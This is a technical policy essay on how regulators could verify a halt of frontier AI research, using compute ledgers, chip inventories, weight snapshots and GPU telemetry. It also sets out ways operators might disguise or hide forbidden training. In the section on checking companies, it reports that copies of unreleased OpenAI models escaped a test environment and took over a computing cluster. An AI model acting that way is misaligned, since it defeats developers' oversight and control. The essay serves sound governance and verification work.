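# Verifying a halt of internal AI research through compute accounting and hardware mechanisms

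## What a halt would stop and what a verifier has to tell apart

A halt on internal AI research is a rule that requires an AI developer to stop specified research on its own computers but lets it keep serving customers and doing safety work on the same machines. Verifying a halt means confirming, from evidence such as records, electricity use and network traffic, that the forbidden work has stopped. The operator, which many technical papers call the "prover", is the developer, or a cloud company acting for it, that runs the computers. The verifier is the government body, or its agent, that checks them. A complete shutdown would be fairly easy to confirm because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. A halt is harder to confirm because the permitted and forbidden work share chips, buildings and often the same AI model.

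### The July letter and the bills in Congress

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for such pacing (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the tools prepared and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

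A halt is the strictest form of what people now call pacing. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, complained that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. Milder versions still need many of the same verification tools, because a government that cannot tell whether research has stopped will also struggle to tell whether it has shrunk to a permitted share.

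No halt law exists in the United States. On 4 December 2026 Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills on the most advanced AI, none of them passed:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July original, which centred on transparency, audits and incident reports; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
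- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a halt. It would let a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set bounds on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development, and it would place government evaluators inside the companies.

The SAFE sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, an order could take effect long before anyone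 was in place to check compliance.

Two other proposals go further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

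### Training and inference

A developer's cluster is a large set of accelerators (chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do many calculations at once) joined by fast network links. Scheduling software assigns each job a set of chips for a period of time. The same chips can train a model one day and run one for customers the next.

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a finished model is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The basic step of inference is the forward pass, in which chips combine the input with the weights, layer by layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next token.

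Training changes them. It repeats a cycle:

1. A forward pass on a batch of examples produces predictions, and a formula condenses their errors into one number, the loss.
2. A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes, for every weight, the gradient: how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
3. The optimiser update moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest form, new weight = old weight − *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient and *η* the step size. Common optimisers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, which take up memory.

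When many accelerators share a training run, they usually have to pool their gradients before each update, so they exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals.

Engineers measure all this in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about 4. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would complete in about 17 days if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Running inference at the same rate for those 17 days would use the same number of FLOP but process three times as many tokens, so a verifier cannot tell from the FLOP count alone whether the chips were used for training or inference.

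### Six kinds of job

Most of what runs on a developer's cluster falls under one of six headings.

1. **Training a successor model.** Thousands of accelerators repeat the training cycle for weeks or months to produce a new general-purpose model.
2. **Reinforcement learning and other post-training.** The developer takes a model that already exists and improves it. In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and optimiser updates shift the weights towards what scored well. The attempts are inference, so a large part of this "training" job can consist of forward passes.
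3. **Small experiments on new methods.** Researchers train small models, or large ones briefly, to find out whether a new algorithm or mix of data helps.
4. **Inference by AI agents doing AI research.** Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Here they propose ideas, write the code for experiments and interpret the results, all with fixed weights.
5. **Inference for customers.** The model answers outside users, who may themselves be running agents.
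6. **Permitted safety work and maintenance fine-tuning.** Staff test models for dangerous behaviour, study how they work inside, and run short bouts of training to repair faults in a model already in service.

A typical halt would forbid jobs 1 to 4 and allow jobs 5 and 6, but no difference in the arithmetic separates the two groups. An agent redesigning a training algorithm for its developer and an agent fixing a customer's website may run the same model on the same type of chip, with only their input and output text to distinguish them. Maintenance fine-tuning also uses the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update as forbidden post-training.

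Job 3 can be hard to detect because it can need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed less than the capacity of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed assumed above, eight chips can do that much computation in under four days. They would make up 0.008% of a cluster of 100,000 chips, so a meter that reads the whole cluster to within 1% would not show them.

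A developer gains little from small experiments alone, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Scher argues that anyone who wants to advance the frontier must test at scales that are easier to detect. So a verifier who misses the small experiments may still catch the larger tests that make them useful. How much protection this gives depends on how far computing power, rather than ideas, limits AI research, and nobody has settled that publicly.

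### How the wording of the rule moves the line

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out several rules that a government could impose on its own companies. The table applies three of them to the six jobs and adds a plain ban on training for comparison.

| Rule | Jobs 1–3: successor training, post-training, experiments | Job 4: agents' research | Job 5: customers | Job 6: safety and maintenance |
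|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing goes to outside customers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Only within the remaining 5% | Only within the remaining 5% | At least 70% | Safety research gets at least 25% |
| AI research may use only models that finished training nine or more months ago | Allowed, with older models as helpers | Older models only | Allowed | Same age limit, unless the rule exempts it |
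| No training of any kind | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Testing allowed, fine-tuning forbidden |

The all-customers rule is the simplest to check, but it is also the bluntest, because chips not serving customers must sit idle and safety work stops too. The rule also has loopholes. A developer could generate training data before the halt and use it afterwards, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient. An outside firm could also use the model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. The verifier would then have to check what happened to the output of each job, as well as whether the job served a customer.

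Any rule that protects safety work has a different problem. Most AI research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about it than a regulator does. The group proposes that developers publish the code and results of everything run on the safety allocation, with a few approved exceptions. Auditors would check only that publication took place, without judging whether the work was safety research. A company that hid capabilities research there would pay for the computing and give the findings to its competitors. The drawback is that researchers may keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which makes the experiments less relevant. The group is unsure of the right balance and suggests starting with an allocation of around 5%, small enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities.

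An age limit on research models and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period both apply almost entirely to job 4. To enforce such a rule, someone has to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. Under a ban on all training, the verifier only has to tell training from inference, which depends on how the chips behave. But Scher expects most realistic restrictions to be harder to enforce by classifying what chips do. A plain training ban would leave agents free to continue research through inference, and it would forbid repairs to models that customers are using.

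The wording of the rule also determines what equipment to build. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm amodo, lists claims that an operator might have to prove: that certain chips do only inference, that the model used for internal research has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has a commercial interest, but its practical point is sound. Some tools can help verify several rules, but others can check only one claim, so a legislature that changes the rule late may have paid for the wrong tools.

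### Undeclared work and forbidden work

Whatever the rule, the verifier usually starts from a declaration, the operator's statement of which jobs ran, on which chips and when. The verifier then has to determine whether anything undeclared ran and whether the declared work is allowed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into undeclared and declared work, then splits each in two. Undeclared work may run on a cluster that the verifier knows about or on a hidden one. Declared work may break the rule because the declaration is false, as when an operator logs successor training as customer inference, or because the operator honestly declares something forbidden and hopes that nobody notices. But a false entry belongs with the undeclared work, since the job that ran is not in the log.

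Evidence that helps answer one question often doesn't help answer the other. Suppose the log lists a job as "fine-tuning, 512 chips, six days". Meters might show that the listed jobs account for all the computing the cluster did, so no secret job ran on it. They would not show whether the fine-tuning fixed a fault or taught the model to do better AI research. An inspector can judge that by reading the job's code and data, but can't learn from them whether other chips are running unlisted jobs.

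In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device that records cryptographic fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later test the operator's account against the fingerprints. They aim to make it infeasible to get the results of undisclosed work out of the building. They explicitly leave it to others to decide what work to permit and to check that declared work complies.

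An operator that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the two checks. Baker and colleagues reason that it would pick the easier one, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weaker check catches it. If a verifier would catch 95% of undeclared jobs but only 20% of forbidden jobs under a harmless label, the operator will use the label, and the chance of catching it is about 20%. Raising the 95% to 99% would not help. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning overlooks an operator that could commit a small violation of each kind, with neither large enough to notice. They suggest stricter thresholds for each check to leave a margin.

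### Checking a company and checking a state

Most of this literature is about verifying treaties. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against states determined to conceal what they do, and that reveal no model weights, data or code to a rival. Scher, who also writes about an international agreement, considers secret data centres the hardest problem. These assumptions lead to designs with tamper-proof enclosures and equipment that neither side has to trust. They also lead to a focus on large-scale activity. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, which covers job 1 well but leaves out most of job 3.

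A government checking a company under its own law is in a much stronger position than one checking another state, because it can compel the company to hand over records, install its own instruments in the building, question staff under oath and prosecute anyone who lies. Scher collects precedents that a domestic halt could borrow almost unchanged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Between states, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, but none has ever done so.

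The AI Futures Project concludes that auditors embedded in the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. If penalties are harsh, it adds, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough. It thinks a company is unlikely to physically tamper with its own data centres to defeat a check, but a treaty partner might tamper with the chips before they arrive. It warns that an international halt without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its accelerators for a time.

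That optimism is reasonable for large, visible jobs. Successor training involves many employees and much money, and few managers would risk prison to hide it. The optimism is less reasonable for small experiments and agents' research, which a handful of people could run, or for work on chips that the developer rents abroad, where the government's inspectors have no right of entry. Legal threats also deter only people, and only from hiding what they know about. According to the Institute for Progress, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together in July 2026 and took over one of the company's computing clusters. If a halt had been in force, an executive could have sworn in good faith that nothing undeclared was running. A verifier with its own readings from the power supply, the chips or the network would not have had to rely on what the executive knew.

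## Metered compute logs checked against a cluster's capacity

The simplest way to look for undeclared work is to check declared jobs and idle periods against a cluster's capacity. If they account for nearly all the computation the cluster could have done in a month, little room remains for anything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term compute accounting for estimating how much computation a customer has consumed. Baker and colleagues add the comparison needed to verify a halt, between all the computation a cluster did and the part that declared jobs explain.

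### The balance

In its basic form the ledger is one equation:

chips held × peak speed × hours = declared work + idle time + remainder

The left side is the most the cluster could have computed. The right side counts each job by the capacity it occupied, so a job that held 1,000 chips for a day counts as 1,000 chip-days even if it ran them well below peak speed. The remainder is the capacity that the records do not account for.

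Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Over 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, the cluster's capacity is

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is the same as 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the records explain 98% of it. The other 2% is 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. That is room for some 5,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, the size of many that led to past innovations. Real jobs never reach peak speed, but even at 40% of it about 2,000 such experiments would fit. So would one large job of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that kept 2,000 chips busy all month. A ledger that closes to within 2% therefore lets a verifier rule out a bigger undeclared job than that in a single month, and nothing smaller.

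Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation at plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the closing stock. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in the pipes, so the inspectors check whether it is larger than those causes can explain. This check is less useful at big plants. With a 1% error, the accounts of a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year can be wrong by 80 kg, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regards 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Large clusters have the same problem. A 2% error is 20 chips in a cluster of 1,000 and 2,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, but a useful experiment needs no more chips in the larger cluster.

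The comparison fails in one respect, because inspectors can't measure compute again after it has been used. Missing plutonium still exists, so they can clean out the pipes and weigh again. If the compute logs for March are bad, inspectors can't correct them with a recount in June.

The remainder also builds up over time. A successor model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the example in the previous section, would need about 6% of the cluster's capacity for a month at 40% of peak speed, which would stand out. Spread over four months, it would need only 1.5% and could go unnoticed within the remainder. Over a year, a 2% remainder amounts to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

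An annual balance can make a steady diversion of compute easier to detect. Over twelve months, the total diverted grows to twelve times the monthly amount, while the total error grows to only about 3.5 times one month's error (the square root of 12) if the monthly errors are random and independent. Errors in the same direction every month do not cancel, however, and a wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips run would cause such errors.

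### Who keeps the records

| Entry | Where it comes from | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Purchase and rental contracts, delivery papers, lists of serial numbers | The operator, or a supplier who helps it |
| Peak speed | The maker's specification, tests on sample chips | The chip maker |
| Hours in use | Job-scheduler logs, cloud bills | Whoever administers the cluster or issues the bills |
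| Utilisation (speed as a share of peak) | Counters on the chips, power readings | Anyone with full control of the host computers |
| Idle time | Scheduler logs, power readings | The cluster's administrators |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) turns these records into an audit procedure. A cloud company calculates the compute used by each of a customer's jobs by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. It then adds up the results for each customer, compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed and reports twice a year. If it cannot measure utilisation, it assumes a standard value or infers one from power use. Avellar and Grunewald designed the audit for export controls. They think it could be running within about a year and rate its effectiveness as medium.

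Such an audit works best when the cloud company and the developer are different firms. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect the billing data they need, and that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter. A developer that runs its own data centres keeps its own usage records, so the verifier would need copies of the scheduler logs as the cluster produces them, stored where the developer's staff cannot edit them.

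The counters are no safer from tampering. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), someone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and the H100 has no sealed log of its own. Comparing several records still helps because changing only one creates a mismatch, but an administrator with access to all of them could change them together.

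### How many hours a job should have taken

Chip-hours are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether a declared job needed all the hours logged for it. If the log lists 10,000 chip-hours for a fine-tuning job that could have finished in 6,000, the other 4,000 could have gone to undeclared work, and the logged total would still match the cluster's capacity.

Baker and colleagues describe one remedy, in which an auditor calculates the declared job's FLOP from the model and the number of tokens, then divides by the speed that well-tuned software would reach. The verifier credits the operator with only that many chip-hours. This prevents a dishonest operator from gaining by overstating a job's chip-hours, but it also penalises honest inefficiency. Suppose the declared jobs took 60 million of the cluster's 72 million chip-hours, at 38% utilisation, and the verifier assumed 40%. It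 would credit only 57 million, and the other 3 million, or 4% of capacity, would look suspicious even though the operator had hidden nothing.

Utilisation is hard to predict that closely. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. It can also vary within a single job. They cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during the training of Llama 3. Large training runs are easier to predict, since many reach about 50%. Customer inference is less predictable, because a developer may leave chips partly unused to keep responses fast. Under a halt, customer inference would probably fill most of the cluster, so the largest entry would also be the least predictable. A 2% remainder is therefore optimistic. A 10% remainder would be enough compute for about 10,000 small experiments a month.

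Counters that register every operation can show more compute than an honest declaration, because training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. The counters include these repeats, which the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token leaves out. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the count from 6 to 8, a third more than declared. A verifier could cap or forbid the repeats, but this would make training substantially less efficient. Inference has no backward pass, so the measured and declared counts normally agree.

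### Chips missing from the inventory

So far we have assumed that the left side of the equation is correct. If the operator leaves 2,000 chips off its inventory, the ledger can still balance while those chips do forbidden research.

US law offers only a partial model for an inventory. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs. Data centres in a programme for pre-approved foreign buyers must keep such logs and report twice a year. A halt law could extend those requirements to US developers.

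Inspectors would still have to check the list against the machines. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Counting stickers is evidently not enough, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. They suggest a signed reply from a running chip as stronger proof.

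Broken chips also need to be tracked, because any that the operator wrote off but kept running would be missing from the ledger. Staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 GPUs each year. At that rate, the example cluster would retire 450 chips a year.

Rented chips are a bigger gap for a developer with money to spend, because the ledger for its own buildings doesn't cover clusters it rents from other companies. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can spread a training run over several providers or accounts to stay below the reporting threshold at each one. They want providers to estimate the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total compute it has used. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information, as banks do to catch fraud. To verify a halt, the balance has to cover the chips used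 by a company and its affiliates, wherever those chips are. Cloud companies' bills would provide an independent record of rented compute, at least where the government can demand them.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points to methods that let different kinds of chip train one model together. An operator could use these methods to add old, unregistered chips to a registered run and push it past a threshold without the regulator's knowledge.

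Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from a worldwide count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect most of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million missing from public view. Smuggling accounts for part of the missing stock. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

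Smaller data centres are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. One image classifier detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner actively hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected.

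They conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known ones does. That conclusion fits a treaty better than a halt at one company. They are confident about known sites partly because a whole site can be switched off as a last resort. A halt that keeps customers online gives up that option, so the monitoring of known chips has to work on its own. A US developer that wanted hidden capacity would also be more likely to rent it through a partner abroad than to build a secret data centre.

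### Shavit's snapshots and the arithmetic of sampling

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to make chip-hours leave a trace, and much of the later work starts from it. The scheme has three steps:

1. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It records a hash of them, a short fingerprint that anyone holding the weights can recompute but that does not reveal them.
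2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run: the data in order, the settings, the random starting point and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. The verifier picks a random sample of chips from a register of owners, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash the operator must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The verifier re-runs short stretches of it on computers that both sides trust.

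The advantage is that one incriminating chip exposes the whole run. If a share *q* of the chips took part and each of them holds a trace, the chance that *s* randomly chosen chips all miss is (1 − *q*)^*s*. To find at least one with probability *p*, the verifier needs

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 1% and *p* = 95%, inspecting 299 chips is enough. The size of the cluster hardly matters, because the same number would be enough for 100,000 chips or a million, provided that 1% took part.

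Small jobs require much larger samples. If eight chips out of 100,000 took part, the verifier would have to inspect about 31,000 to have the same chance of detecting the job. Short jobs are also harder to detect because they leave fewer snapshots. Shavit assumed that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days but only a 26% chance in three. For a three-day job on 1% of the chips, the required sample rises from about 300 to 1,150. An eight-chip experiment that lasted four days would leave no snapshots about 4% of the time, in which case even inspecting every chip would find nothing.

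Shavit's own figures show the same pattern for larger runs. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching each run within 30 days of its end takes about 60 inspections a year if the run used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3,000 if it used 2.6 × 10²⁴, and more than 24,000 if it was the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He also estimated that watching ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten use a chip count twice as large, so the staff would have to roughly double, other things being equal.

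Some of the scheme's limits matter especially for a halt. Shavit excluded small-scale training from the start, and he accepted that some chips would have to be exempt because no one could reliably tell training from other heavy computing. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions of the transcript check, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work. The check is weakest on post-training, because one safeguard would require the operator to commit to its training data in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model often produces that data during training.

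Snapshots look more promising for inference because the weights stay fixed. Repeated snapshots of the same part of the same model should match, and weights that change on a chip declared as "inference" would be a warning sign. But chips would first need trustworthy logging, which the H100 lacks.

### What later work added

For the transcript problem, Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Choi and colleagues for checking which data a model trained on. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they have just seen, and the method uses this to make a false account of the data order harder to invent. But the developer must show the verifier sensitive data, which is less of an obstacle under domestic law than under a treaty.

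Software alone might also confirm the idle entry in the ledger. The verifier sends a chip a short random number, and the chip uses a deliberately slow calculation to expand it into enough data to fill nearly all its memory. The verifier then keeps sending questions whose answers depend on all that data, and times the replies. An H100 can read its 80 GB of memory in about 25 milliseconds. If a hidden job occupied half the memory, the reply would be late, because the chip would have to fetch the missing 40 GB from the host computer, which takes over half a second, or repeat the slow calculation.

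This design is still a sketch, and it is unclear whether a cheater could move part of the work to other processors. It can prove only that a chip is doing nothing else. Versions for chips that do useful work need cryptography that is far too slow for large AI models. Since a power reading can show much more easily that a chip is idle, the method adds little to verifying a halt for now.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a process in which the operator registers what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They think this argument is difficult to make with most verification methods. They also expect that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could be combined for one training run, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small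 data centres.

### Compute reporting in law

Governments have asked developers for compute figures before. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would cross that threshold in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

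The European Union's AI Act still presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Providers must also document the compute they used for training. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining providers of such models.

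The Commission's guidelines accept a compute estimate with an error of up to 30%, based either on the hardware (chips, time, peak speed and utilisation) or on the model's size and training data. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model belongs in a size class, but in a ledger used to verify a halt, a 30% error would hide a large training run for a successor model.

The American order and the European Act both focus on the compute used for particular models. Neither requires a developer to account for what every chip in a cluster did, so they are precedents for reporting one model's compute but not for checking total logged use against the cluster's capacity.

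The limits in proposed treaties would be hard to check with a ledger. Of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would cap training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A monthly remainder of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is twice the lowest cap. The strictest proposal would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and about 20 runs of that size would fit within one month's remainder.

### Which jobs a ledger separates

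A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) lists the amount of computing and its allocation to training or inference among the things that can be verified now or soon. This is fair for the amount if the inventory is sound, but a ledger by itself contains only the operator's chosen label for the allocation.

A ledger constrains successor training more than any other job. Undeclared training has to fit within the capacity left over after declared work or run on chips outside the inventory. If the operator declares it as customer inference, the chip-hours balance, but the verifier can also check customers' bills. A month of training on 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. To pass that off as customer use of a model with 100 billion weights, the operator would have to invent some 50 trillion tokens of traffic and the customers who paid for them. It would be easier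 to claim that the chips served real customers at low utilisation, so the verifier would need a good idea of what utilisation is normal for that service.

Work inside the company can't be checked against an outside customer's bill. Small experiments go unnoticed in the difference between logged use and the cluster's capacity. If the developer runs AI research agents under its own account, they appear in the logs as internal inference, which is enough to catch them when the rule reserves all computing for customers. Where internal use is allowed, the log entry does not distinguish safety testing from capabilities research. Maintenance fine-tuning can also look the same as forbidden post-training, with both logged as a few hundred chips used for a few days under a project name the developer chose.

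## Telling training from inference by the signals of a single GPU

A verifier who has only a ledger must take the operator's word for whether a job was training or inference. The verifier could check by measuring each chip's power draw. In training, the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update each put a different load on the chip's arithmetic units and memory, so the power draw rises and falls with this cycle. The verifier can therefore learn what kind of work is running without seeing any weights, data or customers' text. This would also help detect small experiments, because a job on eight chips is too small to notice in a cluster's totals but is as visible on each of those chips as a large training run.

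In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that such measurements would work against deliberate deception. They thought an operator might make training look like inference just by running it 20% slower, a slowdown that a determined state would accept. Three experiments published in 2026 tested how hard this deception is on GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common type of accelerator.

### Nine counters read once a second

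Nvidia's NVML software library provides readings of a GPU's condition, known as telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of them: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Taking these readings once a second does not slow the GPU down.

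Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre model, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. In the other 185, the chips were idle or doing other work, such as physics simulations, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

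They cut the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and condensed each window into 166 numbers, such as the average power, the growth in memory use and how regularly power rose and fell. A random forest then classified each window as training or something else. The forest consisted of 400 decision trees, each built from a different random selection of labelled examples. Each tree classified the window through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest chose the class that got the most votes.

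On held-out runs, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of GPU out of the fitting and tested the forest on it, accuracy stayed above 99% for every type. But a forest fitted to a single consumer card often got fewer than half the windows right on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need examples from a range of data-centre hardware, but not from every model of chip.

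The forest needs patterns over time because averages are not enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running inference on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt, for instance, can use the chip almost exactly as a training step does.

To test how the method copes with deception, they ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then refitted the classifier with examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. A classifier fitted only to undisguised work did badly on several families and missed one completely, but once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

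A real operator would use a trick that the verifier had not catalogued, so the more useful test leaves one family of tricks out when fitting the classifier and measures detection on that family. Detection averaged 95.2% across the families that used no inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. The worst result was 42.6%, when the operator had a copy of an earlier classifier and scattered small training updates among a large amount of inference. These updates used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones fixed.

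The 43% matters more for a halt than the average, because an operator that wants to cheat will look for the disguise that works best. A verifier might do better by combining the many windows produced by a job that runs for days, but this would add little if the same disguise fools the classifier in the same way each time.

Rahman and Tajdari call inside knowledge of the classifier a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator. That scenario seems more plausible under a domestic law. A company accused of breaking a halt because of a classifier's output would want to examine the classifier in court, and a judge might well allow it. It would be safer to design the check assuming that the operator knows how it works.

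They also argue that energy sets a limit no disguise can remove, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. The argument is sound, but energy limits only how much training an operator can hide. A chip training at full speed can draw about as much power as one serving customers at full speed. An operator could therefore keep hidden training within the energy that the declared inference would have used, though it would process only about a third as many tokens.

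### Readings that pass through the operator's software

All these results depend on the readings being authentic. The sensors are on the chip, but their values reach the verifier through driver software and a monitoring program on the host computer, both controlled by the operator's staff. The staff could invent numbers, or they could record the readings from a real job serving customers and replay them while the chip trains a model. A better classifier would not detect the replay, because the readings would be exactly those of permitted work.

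Rahman and Tajdari accept this and list three protections that a working system would need. The monitoring program must read the counters through a route the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware, and include a fresh number from the verifier so that old readings cannot pass as new. The machine must also prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program, not a substitute that labels everything as inference. Current GPUs do not protect their telemetry this way.

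The problem is smaller where a developer rents chips from an independent cloud company, which usually controls the host computer and can read the counters itself. Telemetry could then help verify a halt fairly soon, unless the cloud company has handed over full control of the machines. In a developer's own data centres, telemetry could reveal mistakes, or staff breaking the rule without management's knowledge, but it could not expose a company willing to falsify its readings.

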